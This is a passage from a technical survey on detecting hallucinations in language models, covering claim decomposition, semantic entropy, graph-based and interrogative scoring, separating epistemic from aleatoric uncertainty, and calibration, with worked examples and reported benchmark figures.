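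Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7 percent for atomic claims and 74.7 percent for molecular ones. A simpler prompt that asked for more context did slightly better, at 76.2 percent, but it often added too much. In a sample of 25 claims, they judged that 52 percent of the molecular claims had the right amount of context, compared with 16 percent for the simpler prompt. Unsupported claims remained hard to catch, with accuracy rising only from 22.4 percent for atomic claims to 38.8 percent for molecular ones.

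A second experiment measured the harm from excess context. In one example, a rewriting step turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim about a compilation album. If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention a compilation, the checker rejects the claim even though the date is correct. This problem affected between 1.7 and 9.6 percent of claims, depending on the rewriting prompt.

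Ambiguous claims also cause errors in methods that resample answers. A model trained on text about two people called Ann Jansson may describe the footballer in one sample and the athlete in the next, and a detector would count the disagreement as uncertainty about the footballer.

### How small should a claim be?

Splitting claims more finely doesn't reliably improve fact-checking. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested whether it helps to split claims into atomic facts, typically two to four per claim, before checking them against a document. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance, had mixed effects on specialised checkers, and multiplied the cost by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers did not perform best on fully atomic claims, and introduced a small model trained to decide how far to split. *CREDENCE* (2026) also notes that aggressive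 splitting can occasionally harm fact-checking.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Splitting helped only when each small claim came with evidence chosen for it. When the checker received the same evidence for every claim, splitting could make results worse.

All of this concerns checks against documents. A method that measures the model's own uncertainty works without documents by generating more text to test each claim, which can work poorly when the claims are very small.

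### Questions that a claim would answer

Regenerating each sentence of a biography would bring back claim-order uncertainty, so Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim into questions instead. Their method first has a language model list the claims in a paragraph. For each claim, it prompts a model twice, each time for three questions that the claim might answer. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The method clusters these three answers with the original claim, computes discrete semantic entropy over the four, and averages the result over the six questions.

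Suppose the claim is "Dahl studied under Halvorsen" and one question is "Who taught Dahl?" If the answers are "Halvorsen", "Halvorsen" and "Berg", three of the four items (the claim and the three answers) agree, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. Suppose another question is "Who influenced Dahl's early work?" and the answers are three other painters. All four items differ, so the entropy is 1.39 nats. This second question raises the average to 0.97 nats because it doesn't ask who taught Dahl, which the model may be fairly sure about. Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of errors in their procedure.

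They also relaxed the test for equivalence, so that two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. A full date therefore matches its year, which avoids the false alarm that strict two-way entailment caused for BSkyB's launch date. But the relaxed test can hide real disagreement, because "Oslo" and "Bergen" can both join a cluster whose first answer is "Norway".

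The test used GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher ROC-AUC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat a version of P(True) that showed GPT-4 the new answers and asked ten times whether the original was true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only once a filter had rejected the most doubtful 20 percent of claims. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from a single model and includes only 45 false claims.

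The method did much worse when Bouchard and colleagues tested a version with one question per claim and six answers. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.61 on biographies and 0.55 on science and geography. Smaller claims probably explain part of the drop. Bouchard and colleagues had more than twenty claims per biography, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had used about seven. A model might turn the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" into the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" But Ryan was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so several answers are correct. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but gives the answer away. A question based on the full sentence, which lists all five professions, works better because only the complete list is correct.

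### Comparing a claim with whole new texts

Instead of asking questions, a detector can repeat the original request and check whether the new texts support the claim. SelfCheckGPT, which the section on semantic entropy compared with other detectors, works this way, as does LUQ, a method from 2024 for long texts. Bouchard and colleagues describe such methods with one formula. For a claim or sentence $s$ and $m$ new texts $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the confidence is

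$$c(s)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta(y_j,s),$$

where $\eta$ measures how well a text agrees with $s$. LUQ scores sentences, and a variant called LUQ-atomic scores claims. Another variant, LUQ-pair, first finds the most similar sentence in each new text, because NLI models have difficulty with long passages.

Graph-based scoring, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also uses the other claims in the new texts. It splits every text into claims and merges the duplicates. It then draws a network in which each claim has a link to every text that entails it. The number of links gives the plain share of texts that support a claim. A measure called closeness centrality also takes into account how near the claim is to the rest of the network. With $m$ texts and $n$ claims, it is

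$$C(s)=\frac{m+2(n-1)}{\sum_{v\ne s}\mathrm{dist}(s,v)},$$

where the distance is the number of links on the shortest path and the sum covers all other texts and claims.

Suppose four texts all call Dahl a painter, and the first three also say that Dahl studied in Oslo. Only the first mentions a prize, and only the fourth mentions a move to Chile. The prize and the move are each supported by one text in four, but closeness is 10/18 = 0.56 for the prize and 10/20 = 0.50 for the move. The prize scores higher because the text that mentions it shares more claims with the others.

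This refinement added little in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues. They used five models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, to write biographies and texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. These are average ROC-AUCs for claims.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that entail the claim | 0.77 | 0.69 |
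| Closeness centrality | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| LUQ-atomic | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Share of texts that don't contradict the claim | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Questions with semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Using more than five new texts gave almost no further improvement. Scores for whole sentences were worse, and the highest ROC-AUC across all models and methods was 0.72.

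### When a new text doesn't mention the claim

A new biography of Dahl may leave out a prize because the model made it up the first time, or because there wasn't room for it. The omission doesn't contradict the claim that he won it. Such omissions are common. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, the new texts together contained two to three times as many distinct claims as the original answer.

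The choice of $\eta$ determines how an omission counts. An NLI model gives each comparison a probability of entailment $p_e$, a probability of contradiction $p_c$, and a probability that the text is neutral. Using $p_e$ counts an omission against the claim, while using $1-p_c$ counts it in the claim's favour. LUQ and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT try to ignore it by leaving out the neutral label:

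$$\eta=\frac{p_e}{p_e+p_c}.$$

This ratio still includes texts that don't mention the claim in the average. Suppose two of ten new texts repeat that Dahl won a prize and the other eight don't mention it. Five of the ten repeat Dahl's birth year and five give a different year. Assume the NLI model assigns a probability of 1 to either entailment or contradiction whenever a text addresses the claim.

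| Rule | Confidence in the prize | Confidence in the birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ratio, if silent texts have $p_e=0.03$ and $p_c=0.01$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ratio, if silent texts have $p_e=0.01$ and $p_c=0.03$ | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The rules rank different claims as more doubtful. With the ratio, the order depends on tiny probabilities that the NLI model assigns to texts it scores as 96 percent neutral.

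Graph-based scoring draws links only for entailment, so omissions and contradictions both appear as missing links. Asking the model questions avoids omissions because each answer has to address the subject, but two different correct answers can then look like disagreement, as with Katherine Ryan's professions. The model may also refuse to answer. Farquhar and colleagues handle this by assigning the maximum entropy if more than half of the answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

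Entailment, which counts omissions against a claim, ranked claims better than both non-contradiction and the ratio for all five models on both sets of topics. This is probably because a model seldom invents the same detail twice. If it makes up a prize in one biography, the others will usually leave the prize out without denying it. Non-contradiction would therefore give many invented details high confidence. The disadvantage of entailment is that it brings back claim-order uncertainty, so a true but minor detail gets low confidence just because the model rarely mentions it.

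The best rule also depends on what the score is for. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged claim scores to rate whole answers about science and geography, non-contradiction had a mean correlation of 0.43 with accuracy, compared with 0.27 for entailment. Entailment did better on biographies, with 0.67 compared with 0.47 for non-contradiction. They suggest that averaging noisier claim scores may explain part of the change.

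### Questioning the model about its own text

Agreement between new texts can be misleading if they all start from the same false premise. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama-3.3-70B described Byrne as an Irish architect and added a firm, a tower and two awards, all false. Three of the five sampled biographies supported the claim that he was an architect, so the claim's support was 0.6. When Fan and colleagues asked for Byrne's profession in a separate session, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

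IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification) combines both tests. It splits each sampled text into claims, writes up to three questions per claim, and collects three answers to each question. The model estimates how much these answers contradict the claim and everything before it in the text. The claim's faithfulness $F$ is one minus the average contradiction. For the claim about Byrne's profession, the contradictions were 0.5, 1 and 1, so $F$ was 0.17.

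Because a false premise can affect later claims, IUQ carries unfaithfulness forward with a weight that shrinks at each step:

$$W(c_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\bigl(1-F(c_j)\bigr)e^{-\lambda(i-j)}.$$

The second claim about Byrne had a faithfulness of 0.40. If the weight halved at each step, its $W$ would be 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 1.02. The final uncertainty is meant to be high when $W$ is high and few sampled texts support the claim.

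Farquhar and colleagues also question the model about each claim, but their prompt includes the text written so far. If that text says Byrne is an architect, the model may well answer on that assumption. IUQ uses a separate session for its questions, which should make a false premise easier to detect.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 people from FActScore and 50 topics from LongFact, using GPT-4o to check the claims against Wikipedia. The figures reported here are average ROC-AUCs. Those for CCP exclude GPT-4o because its token probabilities were unavailable.

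| Method | FActScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Entropy of the short answers | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Share of sampled texts that entail the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

Most of IUQ's accuracy comes from the comparison with whole texts, and the questions add about 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on LongFact. With GPT-4o, IUQ only matched closeness centrality on biographies. The entropy of the short answers alone was a much weaker score, which fits the poor results for questions in the study by Bouchard and colleagues. CCP needs no new texts, but it was far behind the methods that compare whole texts.

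To test whether earlier claims matter, Fan and colleagues compared the answers with the claims that came after instead. On biographies, the average ROC-AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.846, still above the 0.833 for support alone, so roughly two fifths of the gain doesn't depend on the order of the claims. Carrying unfaithfulness forward contributed less, since the average for four of the models fell only from 0.856 to 0.849 without it.

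In IUQ, a claim loses support when another text omits it, but a different answer from the model lowers the claim's faithfulness only if it contradicts the text being checked. When Fan and colleagues asked which award Byrne had received, the model named other awards. Since one person can win several awards, these answers didn't contradict the claim about an invented award, which kept a faithfulness of 0.72. Its support was only 0.2, so in this case comparing texts was better at detecting the invention than asking questions.

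The same model generates the text, writes the questions, answers them and checks for contradictions. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it can hallucinate at any of these steps without the method detecting it.

### The number of model calls

The methods differ greatly in how many extra generations they need. The table gives the counts for an answer with 25 claims, with ten new texts for the methods that use them. The last row is based on the steps that Farquhar and colleagues describe, and the other rows follow the formulas of Bouchard and colleagues. The counts exclude comparisons by an NLI model.

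| Method | Extra generations |
|---|---|
| LUQ, on sentences | 10 |
| Claim entailment or LUQ-atomic | 11 |
| Graph-based scoring | 31 |
| One question per claim, six answers | 176 |
| Six questions per claim, three answers each | 501 |

Claim entailment needs one generation to split the answer and ten for the new texts. Graph-based scoring also has to split each new text and merge its claims with the rest. When a method asks questions about each claim, the number of generations grows with the number of claims, so using larger claims greatly reduces it. At about seven claims per biography, the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues needs around 144 generations instead of 501.

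IUQ uses tokens to generate both new texts and questions. For GPT-4o, 485 long answers produced 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 short answers, or about 126 short answers for each long one. Fan and colleagues estimate that IUQ uses 47.3 percent more tokens than graph-based scoring, but that comparison includes the tokens used to check claims against Wikipedia. A detector in ordinary use wouldn't need those checks, and without them the increase is about 81 percent. Most of the tokens go into checking support and contradictions, because the model has to read the texts repeatedly.

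### From claims back to words

To highlight doubtful words, a program must find the part of the original text behind each claim. CCP also needs this step to compute its score. The step is difficult because claims share words. In the sentence about Dahl's studies, "Dahl" and "studied" belong to every claim in the fine split, so highlighting all the words of the false claim would mark two words that also belong to true claims. Context added during rewriting may not appear in the original sentence. The rule-based segmenter in the MUCH benchmark avoids this problem by cutting the original text directly.

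Another option is to delete doubtful claims and have a language model write a new answer from the rest, which takes one more generation. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, the share of claims that were correct rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. By these figures, the filter also removed more than a third of the correct claims. They warn that the new answer can seem more trustworthy than it is, because readers no longer see which claims were doubtful. Their software therefore also reports the original answer and the score of every claim, including those it removed.

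## Telling missing knowledge from questions with several good answers

A model asked ten times to name a city in France may answer "Paris" five times and "Lyon" five times. Asked ten times where Ingrid Dahl was born, it may answer "Oslo" five times and "Bergen" five times. Semantic entropy is 1 bit in both cases, because each set of answers has two equally common meanings. But both French cities are correct, while at least one of the birthplaces is wrong. Grouping answers by meaning therefore doesn't distinguish epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) from aleatoric uncertainty (here, several good answers).

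*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an ambiguous request is a reason to ask for clarification, while doubt about a fact is a reason to look it up or hand the question over. A request to name any French city requires none of these steps, because many answers are correct.

No formula that uses only the answer probabilities can separate these cases. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove this by defining epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the model's distribution $p$ and the true distribution of answers $p^*$:

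$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}.$$

If the true distribution is half Paris and half Lyon, the gap is zero. If Dahl was born in Oslo, the true distribution assigns Oslo probability 1 and the gap is $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$ bit. The model's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so any score computed from them alone is the same. A method therefore needs further evidence to tell the cases apart, such as a second model, a hint or a reworded question.

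### Disagreement between models

The standard Bayesian remedy uses several versions of a model. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, applied it to systems that write text one token at a time. They trained an ensemble, a set of identical models that start from different random parameters $\theta$, and averaged the predictions. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two terms:

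$$H[p(y\mid x)]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\bigr]+I[y;\theta\mid x].$$

The expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information $I$ measures how much those predictions differ between models, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning is that models learn the same distribution where the training data determine it, and different distributions where the data don't.

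| | City in France | Dahl's birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Paris 0.5, Lyon 0.5 | Oslo 0.9, Bergen 0.1 |
| Model B | Paris 0.5, Lyon 0.5 | Oslo 0.1, Bergen 0.9 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

Malinin and Gales tested ensembles of ten translation models and six speech recognisers. Disagreement among an ensemble's models was most useful for recognising unfamiliar input to the translation models. When an English-to-German system received French sentences, it often copied them into its output with high confidence. Total entropy was therefore lower for French than for English, and its ROC-AUC for detecting French was at most 0.27. The best measure of disagreement, a variant of mutual information, reached 0.81.

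For finding bad output, however, total uncertainty worked better than disagreement. In English-to-German translation, the best measure of total uncertainty scored 46 and the best measure of disagreement scored 29, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 100 is perfect. A sentence can be hard to translate even when all ten models agree on how hard it is, so isolating the epistemic part of the uncertainty may discard useful information about errors.

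Ensembles of large language models are rarely practical. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* that they require training or fine-tuning several models, and that outsiders often have no access to the parameters. They tried an approximation that gave ChatGPT five different sets of example questions instead of using five different models. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions. One can instead compare existing models from different developers. *Uncovering Confident Failures* does this with a few models of similar size, and measures how much less similar their answers are to each other than repeated answers from a single model.

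### A larger model as the reference

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) replace the ensemble with one larger model. A small model might be uncertain about the next token after both "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is". A larger model should be confident about the first, which has one natural continuation, and uncertain about the second, which has many. The researchers classify the small model's uncertainty as epistemic where the larger model is confident, and as roughly aleatoric where both are uncertain.

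They then trained probes to predict this label from the small model's hidden state, so the larger model is needed only for training. The texts were mostly Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, because a larger model that had memorised a passage would be confident for the wrong reason. A small model's entropy usually rises and falls with a larger one's, which would have made the task too easy. The researchers therefore compared only tokens with similar small-model entropy, for example between 2 and 3 bits.

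For LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, a linear probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the smaller model's entropy. The same probe scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on text from question-and-answer forums. These tests excluded all tokens on which the larger model was moderately confident. In a similar experiment with a 65-billion-parameter model, including those tokens lowered accuracy from about 85 percent to about 75 percent.

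The label misses facts that neither model has learned, which is a weakness for fact-checking. If both models are uncertain where an obscure painter was born, the method treats the question as if several answers were correct. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their larger models also have epistemic uncertainty. The method compares tokens and ignores meaning, so it counts a choice between "art" and "painting" as aleatoric. This helps with fact-checking because that choice is about wording, not missing knowledge.

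We can use human responses to check whether a larger model shows how much variation is normal. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used 2,687 text openings, for each of which about 40 people had supplied the next word. The paper compares distributions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If people divide evenly between "art" and "painting" and a model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the distance is 0.4.

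| Compared with people's answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Other people | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |

Even two groups of people differed by 0.42, partly because each group gave only about 20 answers per opening. BLOOM is over a thousand times larger than the smallest GPT-2, but its answers were hardly closer to people's, although its estimates came from fewer samples, which tends to increase the distance. ChatGPT, which had further training on human feedback, was furthest from people. Grouping words with similar meanings didn't change the pattern.

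GPT-2 did worst where people's answers varied most, and much better where the context nearly fixed the next word. This pattern makes the errors less serious for the larger-model method, which depends only on whether a distribution is narrow or wide. But it means the width of a model's distribution is a poor measure of how many continuations people would accept.

### Copying a hint or an earlier answer

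Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no larger model and no training. It builds a new prompt for each of the small model's most likely next tokens. Each prompt contains the original text, the candidate token, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again. For the lake, one prompt would read "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", then the marker, then "Vänern is the largest lake in". If the model lacks the fact, it should copy the candidate token, and its entropy should fall. If many continuations are acceptable, a single example from another document should change the entropy little. The score is the lowest entropy across these prompts.

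This worked as intended in an artificial setting. A small model was trained on questions whose answers were either fixed or redrawn at random every time, and one bit of each question showed which kind it was. The model copied hints only for questions with fixed answers, whether or not the hint was correct.

Results on real text were much weaker. The ROC-AUC was between 0.68 and 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.61 for the 30-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy without hints. Removing the document marker lowered the score in one test from 0.68 to 0.56. The method failed on the Pythia models, with scores of 0.53 and 0.54.

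Yadkori and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to whole answers. Their method, iterative prompting, repeats earlier answers in the prompt and measures how much this changes the probabilities of the next answer. If a model gives Oslo a probability of 0.5 as Dahl's birthplace, and 0.9 once the prompt includes Oslo as an earlier answer, it probably hasn't learned where he was born. If it had, the probabilities should hardly change.

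Tomov and colleagues object that this assumes too much about how models treat context, since other research has found that misleading context can override a model's knowledge. Questions with several good answers are also a problem. If the question asks for a French city and the prompt includes "Paris" as an earlier answer, a model might name Lyon just to avoid repetition, and the method would count that shift as missing knowledge.

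### Clarifying the question

Hou and colleagues vary the question instead of the model. One language model writes several clarifications $C$ of a question $X$, and the model under test answers each clarified version. The entropy of the combined answers $Y$ splits as before, with clarifications in place of models:

$$H[q(Y\mid X)]=I(Y;C\mid X)+\mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[H[q(Y\mid X,C)]\bigr].$$

The two terms swap roles. Mutual information now measures ambiguity because it is high when different readings of a question lead to different answers. Expected entropy is the uncertainty that remains after clarification, which Hou and colleagues attribute mostly to missing knowledge.

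Suppose someone asks when Dahl won the prize, and Dahl won both a school prize and a national one. If the model answers 1929 for the school prize and 1935 for the national one, mutual information is 1 bit and the expected entropy is zero. If it gives each year a probability of one half, whichever prize is meant, mutual information is zero and the expected entropy is 1 bit.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous. GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answered. Mutual information detected the ambiguous questions with a ROC-AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. Replacing GPT-4's clarifications with the dataset's own raised the ROC-AUC to 0.90, so the main difficulty is finding the possible readings.

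The expected entropy is a less reliable measure of missing knowledge. "Name a city in France" needs no clarification, so all the variation in its answers counts toward the expected entropy and looks like missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues state that their interpretation holds only if ambiguity in the input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty.

In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue that the estimate of ambiguity is also confounded, because it depends on the answering model's knowledge. A model with information about only Dahl's national prize may answer 1935 for both prizes, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which makes the question look ambiguous when it isn't. To test for this, they kept the questions and clarifications the same and changed only the answering model. On AmbigQA,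 smaller models detected ambiguity less well than larger ones from the same family, by up to 4.2 points of ROC-AUC.

Their alternative doesn't use the answers. It groups clarifications that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups, weighting each reading by a language model's estimate of its plausibility. Averaged over three benchmarks, the method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that uses answers, and it generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. Most of the gain came from a benchmark of database queries, and the two approaches performed about equally on AmbigQA. All these scores are low. The method also flags questions whose readings share an answer. For example, "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, so a fact-checker could ignore that ambiguity.

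Ambiguity doesn't always make answers vary. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a model can choose one reading without saying so and answer with apparent confidence. In its tests, ambiguous questions received lower uncertainty scores than wrongly answered ones. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification, so the problem is not always a failure to notice the ambiguity.

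### Tests with several correct answers

Clarification can't help when a clear question has several correct answers. To study such questions, Tomov and colleagues extended AmbigQA and *MAQA* (2024), a benchmark with more than 2,000 questions that require several answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For a question asking for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

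They then tested whether uncertainty scores rank questions by the gap between the model's distribution and the true one. The table gives the range of results across six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on a scale that works like ROC-AUC. Each TriviaQA question has one correct answer. The ensemble had three different language models.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA, extended | AmbigQA, extended |
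|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Their proofs explain the good results on TriviaQA. When a question has only one correct answer, the gap is the surprisal of that answer. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, the correct one has a probability of at most 0.25, so the gap is at least 2 bits. High entropy therefore guarantees a large gap, and low entropy usually means a small one if the model is accurate on average.

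This guarantee disappears when a question has several correct answers, even for ensembles. If one model always answers Paris and another always answers Lyon, they disagree as much as possible, but their average matches a true distribution split evenly between the two cities. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores even ranked the gap in the wrong order.

These results are less damaging for fact-checking than they look, because the gap doesn't measure falsehood. A model that gives Elsa 0.99 and Anna 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits but a gap of 1.29 bits, so its low entropy counts as a failure to detect a large error. Yet both names are correct, so the model would never give a wrong answer. The true distribution is also debatable. Tomov and colleagues found similar proportions in other text collections, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown models would approach Wikipedia's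 proportions even with unlimited data.

*Why Don't You Know?* compares correct answers with incorrect ones, which is closer to what a fact-checker needs. When a question had several correct answers, correct responses received higher uncertainty scores and were therefore harder to distinguish from errors, so a detector using these scores would raise more false alarms on such questions.

The proof that no formula can separate the two kinds of uncertainty covers only scores computed from a single distribution. It doesn't rule out methods that measure how a model's predictions change after a hint, or that use its hidden state, and the evidence on those methods is only experimental. The probes in the table did much worse than those of Ahdritz and colleagues, but they had the harder task of predicting the size of the gap for a whole answer. The earlier probes only had to predict whether a larger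 model would be confident about the next token.

Another option is to ask a question with one correct answer, such as "Is Paris a city in France?" The guarantee then applies again, but such a question reveals the answer.

### Do the two categories fit language models?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the distinction suits chatbots. They first argue that researchers define the terms in contradictory ways. Suppose only two models fit the training data, one certain that Dahl was born in Oslo and the other certain of Bergen. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is at its maximum here. Others measure it by how many models remain plausible, which puts it close to its minimum because only two are left. Still others measure it by how far a question lies from the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

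They also cite experiments with image classifiers by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. When the two estimates rise and fall together, a user can learn little from them about which kind of uncertainty is present. The estimators could be at fault rather than the distinction, and Nahum and colleagues offer some support for this. In 62 percent of the settings they tested, their estimate of ambiguity was significantly less correlated with epistemic uncertainty than the answer-based estimate it replaced, and it was never significantly more correlated.

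The argument most specific to chatbots is that being able to ask a follow-up question can make irreducible uncertainty reducible. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the uncertainty is irreducible when the model has to answer at once, but reducible when it can ask which country the user means. Liang and colleagues make the related point that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the information and the kinds of model one takes as given.

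Kirchhof and colleagues want to keep the terms, but ask researchers to state which definition they use and for what purpose. They accept that the distinction remains useful during training, for example when choosing which new data to collect. For conversations, they propose that a model should describe the competing possibilities and what would settle them, instead of reporting two numbers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* treats the claim that two numbers may not be enough as a position rather than an established result, because none of the agent systems it surveyed had implemented the richer design.

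## Errors the model repeats with confidence

A model can assign a high probability to a false answer even when that probability includes no uncertainty about wording, as when it names a popular director who didn't direct the film. Calibration describes how closely such probabilities match the share of answers that are correct.

### Calibration

Suppose a model's confidence is the probability of its most likely answer. The model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence suggests. For example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 should be correct. If only 60 percent are, the model is overconfident at that level.

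| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

This model is perfectly calibrated, yet nearly half of its 95 errors have a confidence of 0.95. An answer with probability 0.95 has a 60 percent chance of appearing in all of ten samples. About 27 of the 95 errors would therefore have a semantic entropy of zero.

Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. If the model gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.905, it would still be calibrated, because 905 of them are right. But its ROC-AUC for detecting errors would fall from 0.74 to 0.5.

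Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. Open-ended questions are harder to study because the probability of one meaning is spread over many wordings.

### Why predicting tokens can calibrate meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether calibration extends to meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. A model's semantic confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group has the right answer.

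Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so calibration over meanings is not an obvious result. The explanation of Nakkiran and colleagues is that miscalibration would leave an easy improvement unused. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on some questions but is right on only 60 percent of them. It could then predict its training text better by making every wording of its main answer less likely:

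$$\tilde p(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\tau(c)\,\mathbb{1}[y\in C^*]\bigr).$$

Here $C^*$ is the most likely meaning, $c$ is its probability, and $\tau(c)$ sets the size of the correction at that level of confidence. With $\tau(0.7)=-0.44$, the probability of $C^*$ falls from 0.7 to 0.6, which lowers the average surprisal of the correct answer by 0.03 bits. If no such correction helps at any level of confidence, the model is calibrated.

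Nakkiran and colleagues prove that last statement and its converse. The rest of the argument is less certain. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They also argue that this correction is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing anything, how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning. This only requires the model to predict which answer it will give, not which answer is correct. They prove a weaker result about how easy the correction is, that a small addition to the model could make it if that addition had the probability of the main meaning at each point in the answer.

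One study ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Answering in a sentence rather than a word made little difference. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were right less often.

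The theory applies only to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions make false answers likely. A model can match its training text and still be wrong if that text is wrong.

### Later training and written reasoning

The argument depends on a training loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well, which doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Many of the instruction-tuned models in the tests were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which was further trained with direct preference optimisation on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This method doesn't reward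 accurate probabilities either.

Base models became underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the right number and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 0.6. The theory allows for this because a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. To test that explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small adapters to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated.

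Researchers have mostly tested the detectors in earlier sections on instruction-tuned models, where agreement between samples may partly reflect later training that concentrated probability on one answer. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, and a lower temperature would also usually raise the confidence without making the main answer more accurate.

### Correcting the probabilities with reference cases

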